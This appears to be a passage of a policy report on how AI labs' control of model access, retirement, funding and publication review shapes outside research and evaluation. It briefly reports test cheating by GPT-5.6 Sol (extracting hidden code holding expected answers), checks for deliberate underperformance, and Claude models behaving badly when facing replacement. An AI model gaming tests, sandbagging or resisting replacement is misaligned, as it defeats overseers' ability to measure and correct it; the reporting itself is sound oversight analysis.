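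The June figures are already out of date. On October 23, OpenAI shut down GPT-4, which 6,513 of the papers had used, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which 3,513 had used. By December 11, nearly every model that the labs had deprecated by June will be shut down, so the share of papers that used at least one shut-down model should be close to 72 percent. OpenAI has also announced that it will shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, and 6,502 papers used GPT-4o.

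Researchers often make the problem worse by not recording which version of a model they used. Only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. "GPT-4" could mean any of several versions that behaved differently, so even someone with access to all of them would not know which one to run.

For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2022. They found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in 5,242 papers, and 78 percent of those mentions were of closed commercial models. For models with a known retirement date, the median time from a paper's publication to the model's retirement was 538 days. In 42 percent of all mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years.

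A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it. Peer review and publication can take much of a year, which is a large part of the life of a model that lasts 16 months.

The median leaves out open-weight models, which have no retirement date, and GPT-4o, which had none when the team collected its data. GPT-4o appeared in about 1,300 papers. It is now due to retire on January 14, 2027, so any GPT-4o paper published after January 14, 2025, belongs in the two-year group. If there are 1,000 such papers, the group's share rises from 42 to about 53 percent. Wolfrath's team also used an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o to extract the model names, so their study will soon be hard to repeat exactly. Dong's team avoided this problem by using open-weight models.

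A hospital choosing a model in 2026 would want to know whether a published method for catching wrong diagnoses worked, even if it might not care much how GPT-4 performed in 2024. A doctor who doubts the result needs the original model to tell whether the study was wrong or the newer model behaves differently.

Dong and colleagues propose that authors report each model's exact version, the platform they used to access it, its retirement status, the cost, and a plan for when it is no longer available. The plan could be to publish all the model's answers or to repeat the work on an open-weight model. With published answers, others can check the analysis but can't test how the model would have responded to a different question. An open-weight comparison is easier to rerun, but it can't resolve disputes about the closed model.

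Even when a model is still available, researchers may not be able to rerun an old experiment in the same way. They often set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero for more consistent results. Google deprecated this setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the latest version of its API in October.

### What Anthropic keeps

In November 2025, Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to store the answers. It made these commitments partly for safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also thinks models might have interests that matter morally, though it considers this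 speculative.

The pledge matters for research because nobody could ever run a model again if Anthropic deleted its weights. But it doesn't give outside researchers a copy, continued access or a right to have an experiment rerun. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement takes models away from ongoing and comparative studies, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, unless a cloud company still hosts the model, anyone who wants to recheck a finding about a retired Claude model needs Anthropic's cooperation, which is awkward if the finding was unflattering.

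Anthropic could close much of this gap by loading each old model for a few days a year, running experiments that outside researchers submit, and publishing the results whether or not they reflect well on the company. This would avoid most of the expense Anthropic cites, which comes from keeping many models available at once.

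## Early access and what its terms let recipients test and publish

Labs decide who may use a model before its release. Some recipients are customers, and others are security teams, government institutes and independent evaluators who need early access to prepare for the model or warn the public about it. A lab can limit what these recipients test and publish, and it can usually revoke their access.

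### What early access is worth

Early access gives an ordinary customer a modest head start. A company that needs six weeks to move its product to a new model can be ready on release day if it gets the model six weeks early. Without early access, an equally fast competitor will be ready six weeks later. After that the two are level, unless the first has won customers in the meantime.

Security teams gain more from early access, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank. Their advantage is also temporary. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have models as good as its best security model within 6 to 12 months.

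Independent evaluators depend on early access more than other recipients do, because it includes things no customer can buy. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version that presumably lacked the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and also answered questions about the risks (METR, 2026). Such access affects what an evaluator can conclude. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), reviewing GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

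A foundation could pay for the tokens used in testing, but it could not buy an unreleased model or the answers to a checklist. METR's tests in 2025 limited each run to 2 million tokens, according to Sato, who works there. A thousand runs at that limit would cost $8,000 if the lab charged every token at Claude Opus 5.5's input price, and $40,000 at its output price. Longer tasks now use more tokens, but a foundation could still afford them.

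### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too risky to sell openly. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to defenders instead. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software got access.

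Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for this work and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. If the full $100 million had gone to only the first 50 or so participants, each would have received about $2 million on average, as much as OpenAI offered each Y Combinator startup for equity. Once the credits ended, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than six times the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

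By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company said that checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become the slow part.

Glasswing's credits probably created less lock-in than credits given to startups do. A flaw that a partner has fixed stays fixed whichever model the partner uses next, and a scan of existing code eventually ends. Switching would have become harder as partners began using the model to write patches and check new software before release. But at first this hardly mattered, because by Anthropic's account no rival had a comparable model. Partners needed Anthropic's permission to use one, though they depended on it somewhat less after August, when OpenAI's Daybreak tiers gave approved defenders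 a second place to apply.

The Pentagon's behavior shows how valuable that permission was. Babu reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that in May the department was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the US government while it hurried to replace Claude elsewhere. Mythos was the one product it could not easily get from another company.

European authorities had almost no access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while Britain was already running its own tests, according to The Decoder. Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, but no European institution could see the findings. Finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access. After a standoff of several weeks, Anthropic let in ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, making it the first EU institution in the program, The Next Web reported.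 In the United States, a Federal Reserve vice chair said that banks of all sizes were worried about access, according to GARP (2026).

European law gave regulators only limited help. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk, apparently even without evaluating it. But Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market.

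Organizations outside the program still benefited from it. When a partner repairs a widely used operating system or browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic chose its June group on this basis, estimating that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small bank was therefore unlikely to qualify, though its software suppliers might. Without access, the bank could not use the model to search software it had written for itself.

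In October, Anthropic opened its advanced security features to any organization that qualified for one of three tiers. Glasswing members moved to the most permissive tier, which allows up to 25 users per organization. Anthropic and the US government review applications for that tier together, so an electric utility outside the US now needs approval from both, and neither answers to the utility's regulator.

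### Written conditions

Early access contracts are mostly private, though some of their conditions have become public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that labs usually negotiate each contract separately and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information.

Confidentiality is the most common restriction. Participants in Glasswing had to sign confidentiality agreements, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. Anthropic told Reuters that partners had asked for this because they feared attackers would target them if their findings got out. Anthropic loosened the terms in May. Participants may now share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, the media or the public, provided they follow the usual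 practice of giving a software maker time to fix a flaw first. Until then, participants could not freely share findings that would help outsiders, even though the program existed to make software safer.

A confidentiality clause that covers a model's performance bars recipients from publishing benchmarks, even without an explicit ban on doing so. Some contracts also restrict what recipients may build. California State University's, for example, forbids using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models.

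Short access periods can limit testing as much as contract terms do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. It also found that the time labs allow ranges from none to more than 20 working days. A short test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability, because evaluators need time to fix their own software, try better prompts and run tests again. A team that loses two working days to a broken test environment loses 40 percent of a five-day test, compared with 10 percent of a 20-day test.

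The lab also decides whether to invite outside testers. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the framework 25 percent on third-party replication of evaluations, because the framework recognizes outside testing but doesn't commit OpenAI to it.

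Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the October scheme with three tiers, has the most detailed public terms. Verified security workers get fewer refusals, and in return Anthropic usually keeps a record of their data to look for misuse. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, which covers analyzing malware and confirming flaws. Only organizations can get access for developing attack tools, even for authorized tests. A firm needs separate approval to use the program for clients, and it can lose its place if it starts without that approval. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its terms for schools give it a similar right if it believes there is misuse.

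Windsurf had not broken any such rule when it lost most of its Claude capacity on less than five days' notice. Government orders can end access even faster. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned after about two weeks. No promise from Anthropic could have protected customers, and only those with a second supplier or another Claude model could keep working.

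### OpenAI's review of METR's reports

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and published a report whose "Note on independence" disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed the text. When readers asked what the review had removed, Sato answered on the forum LessWrong that METR had cut details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report sent to OpenAI on August 1, six days before the release. Sato added that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

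METR's early pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude had stricter terms. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, non-disclosure agreements gave it no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version. The terms have since improved, though not steadily.

| METR's work | Date | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude pilots | 2023 | No right to disclose findings outside the labs |
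| GPT-5 evaluation | August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the report |
| Frontier Risk Report | 2026 | No company could veto it, but each could redact its own information or leave |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | June 2026 | OpenAI reviewed and had to approve the report |

METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol explains most fully how a lab can review an evaluator's findings before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post because METR had seen sensitive information. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and would not judge conclusions about safety. METR made no changes that it considered problematic. But it told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on private information, so METR does not want the public to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

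OpenAI approved a METR post that made GPT-5.6 Sol look bad. The model cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it threw out the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it trusted none of these figures. A company that used its review to protect its reputation would probably have objected. But the public sees only the reports that a lab approves, so this one is not evidence of how often a lab would refuse.

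For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company showed METR its most capable internal models and approved which private facts METR could publish, but none could approve the report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. In exchange, METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the use of its private information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

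Silent withdrawal can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose five labs join such a project, two of them have weak safeguards, and one of those two leaves. The report would then show weak safeguards at one lab out of four instead of two out of five. Announcing the participants at the start would fix this, though some labs might then refuse to join.

METR has more freedom when a lab asks it to comment on the lab's own document. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and gave METR additional private material. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that it did not adequately support this conclusion. METR later published an updated version of its review, with an appendix on how the two versions differ.

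### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI systems on very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 leading mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had set a record on it. The same day, a revised version of Epoch's paper acknowledged for the first time that OpenAI had supported the work.

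OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark received wide attention in January 2025, after the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that earlier versions of the benchmark's paper had not mentioned OpenAI and that many people who worked on the benchmark had not known who was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the benchmark. Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI. Its agreement with OpenAI kept it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch admitted that it had not communicated clearly about the relationship, and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* also reports its admission that it should have been more open.

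OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch kept back a separate set so that it could check results independently, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the rest. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But OpenAI paid for the test, had most of the answers and announced a record score, so it is asking outsiders to trust an unwritten promise.

OpenAI's funding did less damage than Epoch's initial silence about it. Benchmarks cost money, and labs have good reasons to want hard ones. If Epoch had named OpenAI from the start, mathematicians could have considered that when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have waited for results on the held-out problems before believing the record score.

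### The Sora leak

In 2024, OpenAI gave about 300 testers and creative partners early access to its video generator Sora, according to C21Media. On November 26, a group of them gave the public access to the tool through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, and published an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) describes the group as volunteers protesting what they considered exploitative practices.

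Artists who leaked OpenAI's Sora video model complained in a letter that the company wanted unpaid testing and favorable publicity, and that testers needed its approval for anything they shared publicly. They said they were not against AI. OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had helped it choose features and safeguards, and that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to use the tool or give feedback, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). OpenAI did require artists to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private.

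These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a tester could be free to stay silent and still need permission to publish. If the letter was right about approval, the public was more likely to see films that made Sora look good than films that showed its failures, whatever OpenAI intended.

OpenAI closed access after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. It seems to have done so for all early users, including any who were not involved in the protest. The public doesn't know how many of the 300 supported the leak. Publishing access also let strangers use an unreleased video generator, a risk that a critical review would not have created. The approval rule left unhappy testers with poor choices: keep quiet, ask OpenAI for permission to criticize it, or break the terms.

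### Why labs attach conditions

Labs have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible word could infer its size and details of its design. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model or study its safety filters learn how to get past those filters, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. An evaluator who works for several labs might also accidentally pass know-how from one to another. METR agrees that labs should be able to share technical details in confidence, and finds it "very reasonable" for them to check outside reports for accidental leaks.

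Some secrecy also protects the public. If a security team announces a flaw before the software maker has fixed it, criminals can use it. Similarly, if an evaluator publishes the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, criminals can use those prompts.

Outside testing takes up staff time, which labs need most just before a release. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and protect the model, and a longer test can delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have already solved most of these problems. Companies in those industries give auditors temporary accounts, let them read sensitive documents only on site, and appoint one person to handle requests.

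Evaluators can help by keeping their own systems secure. METR (2026) tests its defenses at least once a year with outside help, and its systems escalate any security alert left unresolved for 12 hours. A small university group can't easily match that, so strict security requirements may leave labs with a handful of established evaluators, each working repeatedly with the same few labs.

These reasons justify a check for secrets, but they do not require a lab to control an evaluator's conclusions. A contract could let the lab remove specified kinds of technical detail and require the evaluator to say how much the lab removed. METR came close to this in its Frontier Risk Report, which includes a statement about redactions that mattered to its conclusions, though METR itself judged which redactions mattered.

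### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Researchers without a contract can test any released model, but a lab may treat their tests as misuse and suspend their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked labs to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, so that labs would not choose their own evaluators.

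Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower version, in which governments or labs would protect researchers and auditors who follow agreed good practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap that would leave people harmed by careless testing with nobody to hold responsible.

Anthropic's verification program already offers part of this protection for security work by letting verified users do things that would otherwise trigger a block, but Anthropic can withdraw that permission. A legal safe harbor would let a suspended researcher argue before a judge that the work was legitimate. But a court case takes months and the suspension is immediate, so a researcher with a conference deadline would get more from a quick appeal to someone outside the lab.

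Labs also have trouble judging good faith from an account's activity alone, because someone testing whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack can send the same words as someone who wants the help. Identity checks partly solve this, but they shut out people who have no institutional affiliation or want to stay anonymous.

A safe harbor would not have helped in the three cases above either. METR, Epoch and the Sora testers all had the lab's permission for their access, and the limits on them came from agreements they had accepted. A law against retaliation also does not oblige a lab to show anyone an unreleased model.

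### Evaluators who refuse lab money

METR says it takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. Barnes, its founder, earlier described METR as open to donations from individual lab employees other than senior decision-makers, up to half of its funding.

METR still uses "significant free tokens" from labs, which it discloses. It could pay for its tokens instead. Epoch AI got a $600,000 compute budget from a July 2026 grant by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to the list of funders that Epoch publishes with dates and amounts. Publishing such a list is an easy way to avoid repeating the FrontierMath affair, because anyone who doubts a result can see who paid.

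Replacing a lab's money can create dependence on another funder. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A foundation does not sell models, so it has less reason than a lab to care about a particular benchmark result, but Epoch would struggle to replace this funding.

Even with independent funding, METR would have to ask labs for early access to their next models, and it writes that its work relies on good working relationships with the companies it assesses. Governments have more leverage over access than foundations do. Labs that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code does not define "appropriate", so a lab could plausibly apply the word to a few days with a chat window. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels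 of access, ranging from only sending prompts and reading answers to examining the model's inner workings and fine-tuning it.

### Required audits

If audits were required by law, labs could no longer choose whether to invite them. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law requiring such audits. Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the law could not quietly leave halfway through, as companies could in METR's pilot.

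An auditor's independence depends heavily on who chooses and pays it. An auditor with two labs as clients, each buying an audit of the same size, would lose half its income if one left. Accountants who audit ordinary companies have thousands of other possible clients, but there are very few frontier AI labs. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms keep labs from shopping for a lenient firm, and that people wait before moving between labs and auditors. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Some of them have an interest in the idea because they work at organizations that would probably carry out such audits, but these rules would restrict their own employers.

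Auditors also need to see enough to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best outside assessments today, which rely heavily on what the lab tells the assessor. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the lab. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels, and a law requiring an audit in 2028 doesn't guarantee that auditors will know how by then.

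An annual audit is slow compared with the pace of releases. Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after releasing it, so a model like that could be released and withdrawn between two audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want auditors to state when their findings stop applying and to check again after major releases.

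Audit rules aimed at the lab would do little for other recipients of early access. A bank waiting for a security model, or an artist who must clear a public comment with the lab, would gain no new rights. Their position depends on the terms they sign. The most useful change for them may be the one Anthropic made to Glasswing in May, when it added permission to share findings after partners had already joined. A regulator or a large customer could ask for that permission before signing.

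## Whether dependence makes recipients less critical

A contract can forbid a recipient to publish, as METR's first agreements with the labs did. A separate worry is that recipients stay quiet when no contract requires it, because they cannot afford to lose the lab's goodwill. The argument has five premises:

- Leaving the lab would cost the recipient a lot.
- The lab can withdraw its credits or access whenever it likes.
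- Recipients expect that it would do so if they criticized it.
- They therefore test less, or say less, than they otherwise would.
- Nobody else tests or says those things instead.

Even without a threat from the lab, a recipient can hold back criticism because it guesses the lab would react badly. But the public loses little if outsiders publish what recipients hold back.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how dissatisfied customers can leave ("exit") or complain in the hope that the supplier will improve ("voice"). Customers who can leave easily seldom bother to complain, while those who can't leave can only complain, so they may do it more. Lock-in alone should therefore make recipients more critical.

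Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, tested the idea using complaints about local telephone service. Their theoretical model could not predict whether complaints would rise or fall with competition, but they found considerable support for Hirschman's argument in the data.

An evaluator that publicly embarrasses a lab may not get access to its next model, whereas a household can complain to its phone company without expecting to lose its line. A bank that relies on Claude has good reason to tell Anthropic privately that the service is slow, but little reason to publish a paper on Claude's flaws. Lock-in could therefore increase private complaints while reducing public criticism. The private complaints may not achieve much because, as Hirschman argued, a supplier listens more carefully to a customer who could leave.

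Recipients with less left to lose do criticize labs. Windsurf's chief executive complained publicly about Anthropic in June 2025, after Anthropic had cut most of the company's supply. People inside a dependent institution can also criticize a lab freely if they didn't sign the deal, as California State University's faculty did in their petition.

### Whether labs punish critics

Leaving a lab is easy for a startup whose product consists only of prompts, very hard for an evaluator, and somewhere in between for academics. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) concluded that it was becoming infeasible to publish at the leading conferences on language processing without using industry's artifacts and contributions. But a company cannot take back everything it has given researchers. Google, for example, cannot withdraw BERT, a language model whose weights it published in 2018.

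The labs' power to withdraw access is clearer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Neither paper gives figures on how often either happens.

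Social media companies have a longer record of conflict with outside researchers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) lists several cases. Facebook made legal threats against a New York University project that collected data on its advertising without authorization. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it reported that hate speech on the platform had risen. X also told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Only the lawsuit clearly followed an unflattering publication, and the other two were at least partly about who may hold users' data. But a researcher deciding whether to publish may not be able to tell whether a company objects to criticism or to how its users' data is held.

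No comparable case of an AI lab punishing a recipient for criticism has become public. In the nearest dispute, three former OpenAI employees said in October 2026 that the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Even if the employees are right, a company's treatment of its staff is only indirect evidence of how it would treat a university or an evaluator.

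Evidence on what recipients expect consists mostly of warnings. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to future models, and that fear of a media backlash could also make them soften their conclusions. Bak-Coleman's team suggests that social media researchers who rely on a company's API may hesitate to publish work based on data they collected without it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, several of whom worried about commercial influence on their field and the neutrality of industry research. They also valued industry's data and talent. Worries about other people's research are much weaker evidence than a researcher's admission of having shelved a finding.

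### What sponsors do to medical research

Medicine has by far the most evidence on whether funding changes what researchers publish. The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and others for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical studies. It combined 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

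| How often sponsored studies had | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agreed with their own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The figure on harms is too imprecise to show whether sponsored and independent studies differ, because its interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

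Carelessness in the sponsored studies does not explain the gap, because the two groups of studies did about equally well on the usual checks for bias, such as how a trial assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

Sponsors can get favorable results honestly by choosing what to test. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview that found most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can't show that a rival's drug works better. Sponsors can also report selectively, and researchers have found gaps between what drug companies planned to measure and what they published. Some of the tendency toward favorable results may be harmless, since companies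 more often pay for a trial when they already have reason to think the drug works.

These mechanisms work only when a sponsor helps design the study or controls its data. A lab that gives a researcher $1,000 in credits usually does neither, so 1.27 is probably too high an estimate for credits. The comparison fits better when a lab commissions a benchmark, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, or pays for an evaluation of its own model.

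### The Meta election studies

Social media researchers are in a position closer to that of AI evaluators, because they need the company's data more than its money. In 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a group of American academics run experiments on its users during the presidential election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur, which involved more than 500 hours of meetings and 41 interviews.

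In *Independence by Permission* (*Science*, 2023), Wagner concluded that the studies from Meta's 2020 US election research partnership were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed. Wagner explained the limits in an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). The academics chose the analyses and how to present the results, but Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them test new features that might reduce polarization. They also never held the raw data and had to work through Meta's staff.

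One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After Science accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used such data. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld the data or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former Meta employees said that staff would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything the academics hadn't asked about.

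The first four papers also came from the experiments that Meta's researchers had expected to show the smallest effects, so many early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for the country's divisions. But those experiments were the quickest to analyze, so both sides had an ordinary reason to publish them first.

Meta says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* (2023) that the academics had full independence. Several of the researchers, and Wagner himself, told CJR, a journalism magazine, that Meta had provided virtually all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence the work. These accounts can be true even if Meta knew of questions the researchers had not thought to ask.

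In one example from Bak-Coleman's team, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during one of the experiments, which reduced how much of it users saw. The published paper did not mention this, so reviewers could not allow for it. This happened because the academics depended on Meta to tell them what it was doing to its own platform, not because they censored themselves. An AI evaluator depends on a lab in much the same way when it asks how the lab trained a model or which safeguards are running.

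### Hidden ties and choice of topic

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked at 295 articles on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and their sister journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period that each journal's rules cover. They found such ties in 49 percent of the articles, but a reader could have identified them in only 20 percent. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties that the authors should have declared.

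These numbers are probably too low. When the team compared public records with journal editors' résumés, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which the editors had industry funding. But the ties vary a lot. Under Science's five-year rule, one paper written with a Google employee four years earlier counts the same as a large grant from Meta.

Industry ties were also more common than average in articles about people sharing misinformation and rare in articles about how platforms work. Companies would presumably prefer the misinformation research, because it attributes the problem to users' choices rather than to the product. But research on social media and mental health, which could embarrass the companies just as much, had ties about as often as the field as a whole. The study could not determine whether the companies had changed what scientists worked on or had supported scientists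 whose interests already suited them.

### Choosing friends or changing them

A lab can end up with uncritical recipients without changing anyone's views. Suppose 100 researchers each publish two papers a year. Half are wary of the lab and criticize it in 40 percent of their papers, while the other half admire it and criticize it in 10 percent. The lab gives credits to 30 of the admirers, who use them to double their output, and nobody's opinion of the lab changes.

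The credits have not made recipients less critical, even though recipients now criticize the lab in 10 percent of their papers and everyone else does so in 31 percent. The recipients already admired the lab, and the credits led them to write more papers, some of which are critical. The number of critical papers has therefore risen from 50 to 56 a year, but their share of the literature has fallen from 25 to about 22 percent, which could mislead anyone who judges the lab by that share. If the credits had also made recipients half as critical as before, there would be six fewer critical papers a year.

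Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) call the first process industrial selection, and think it works because the funder doesn't need to interfere with the scientists' work. Selection needs a different remedy from influence. A public funder can offset selection by paying for the research that labs pass over, but that would not help a recipient who is afraid to publish.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tried to measure influence more directly, outside technology. It tracked American companies, the nonprofits their foundations supported, and the comments both sent to federal regulators between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a grant of at least $5,000, a nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that the donor had also commented on, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The nonprofits' comments also tended to resemble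 the donors'. The study allowed for the fact that companies support causes close to their own interests, though a company might still time a grant for when it knows a nonprofit is about to comment. The grants were followed by more speech rather than silence, and a lab could gain in the same way from recipients who praise it. Anthropic's science program already requires recipients to let it use their names in advertising.

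The other study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), was a randomized experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59 percent. The experiment moved some factories to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

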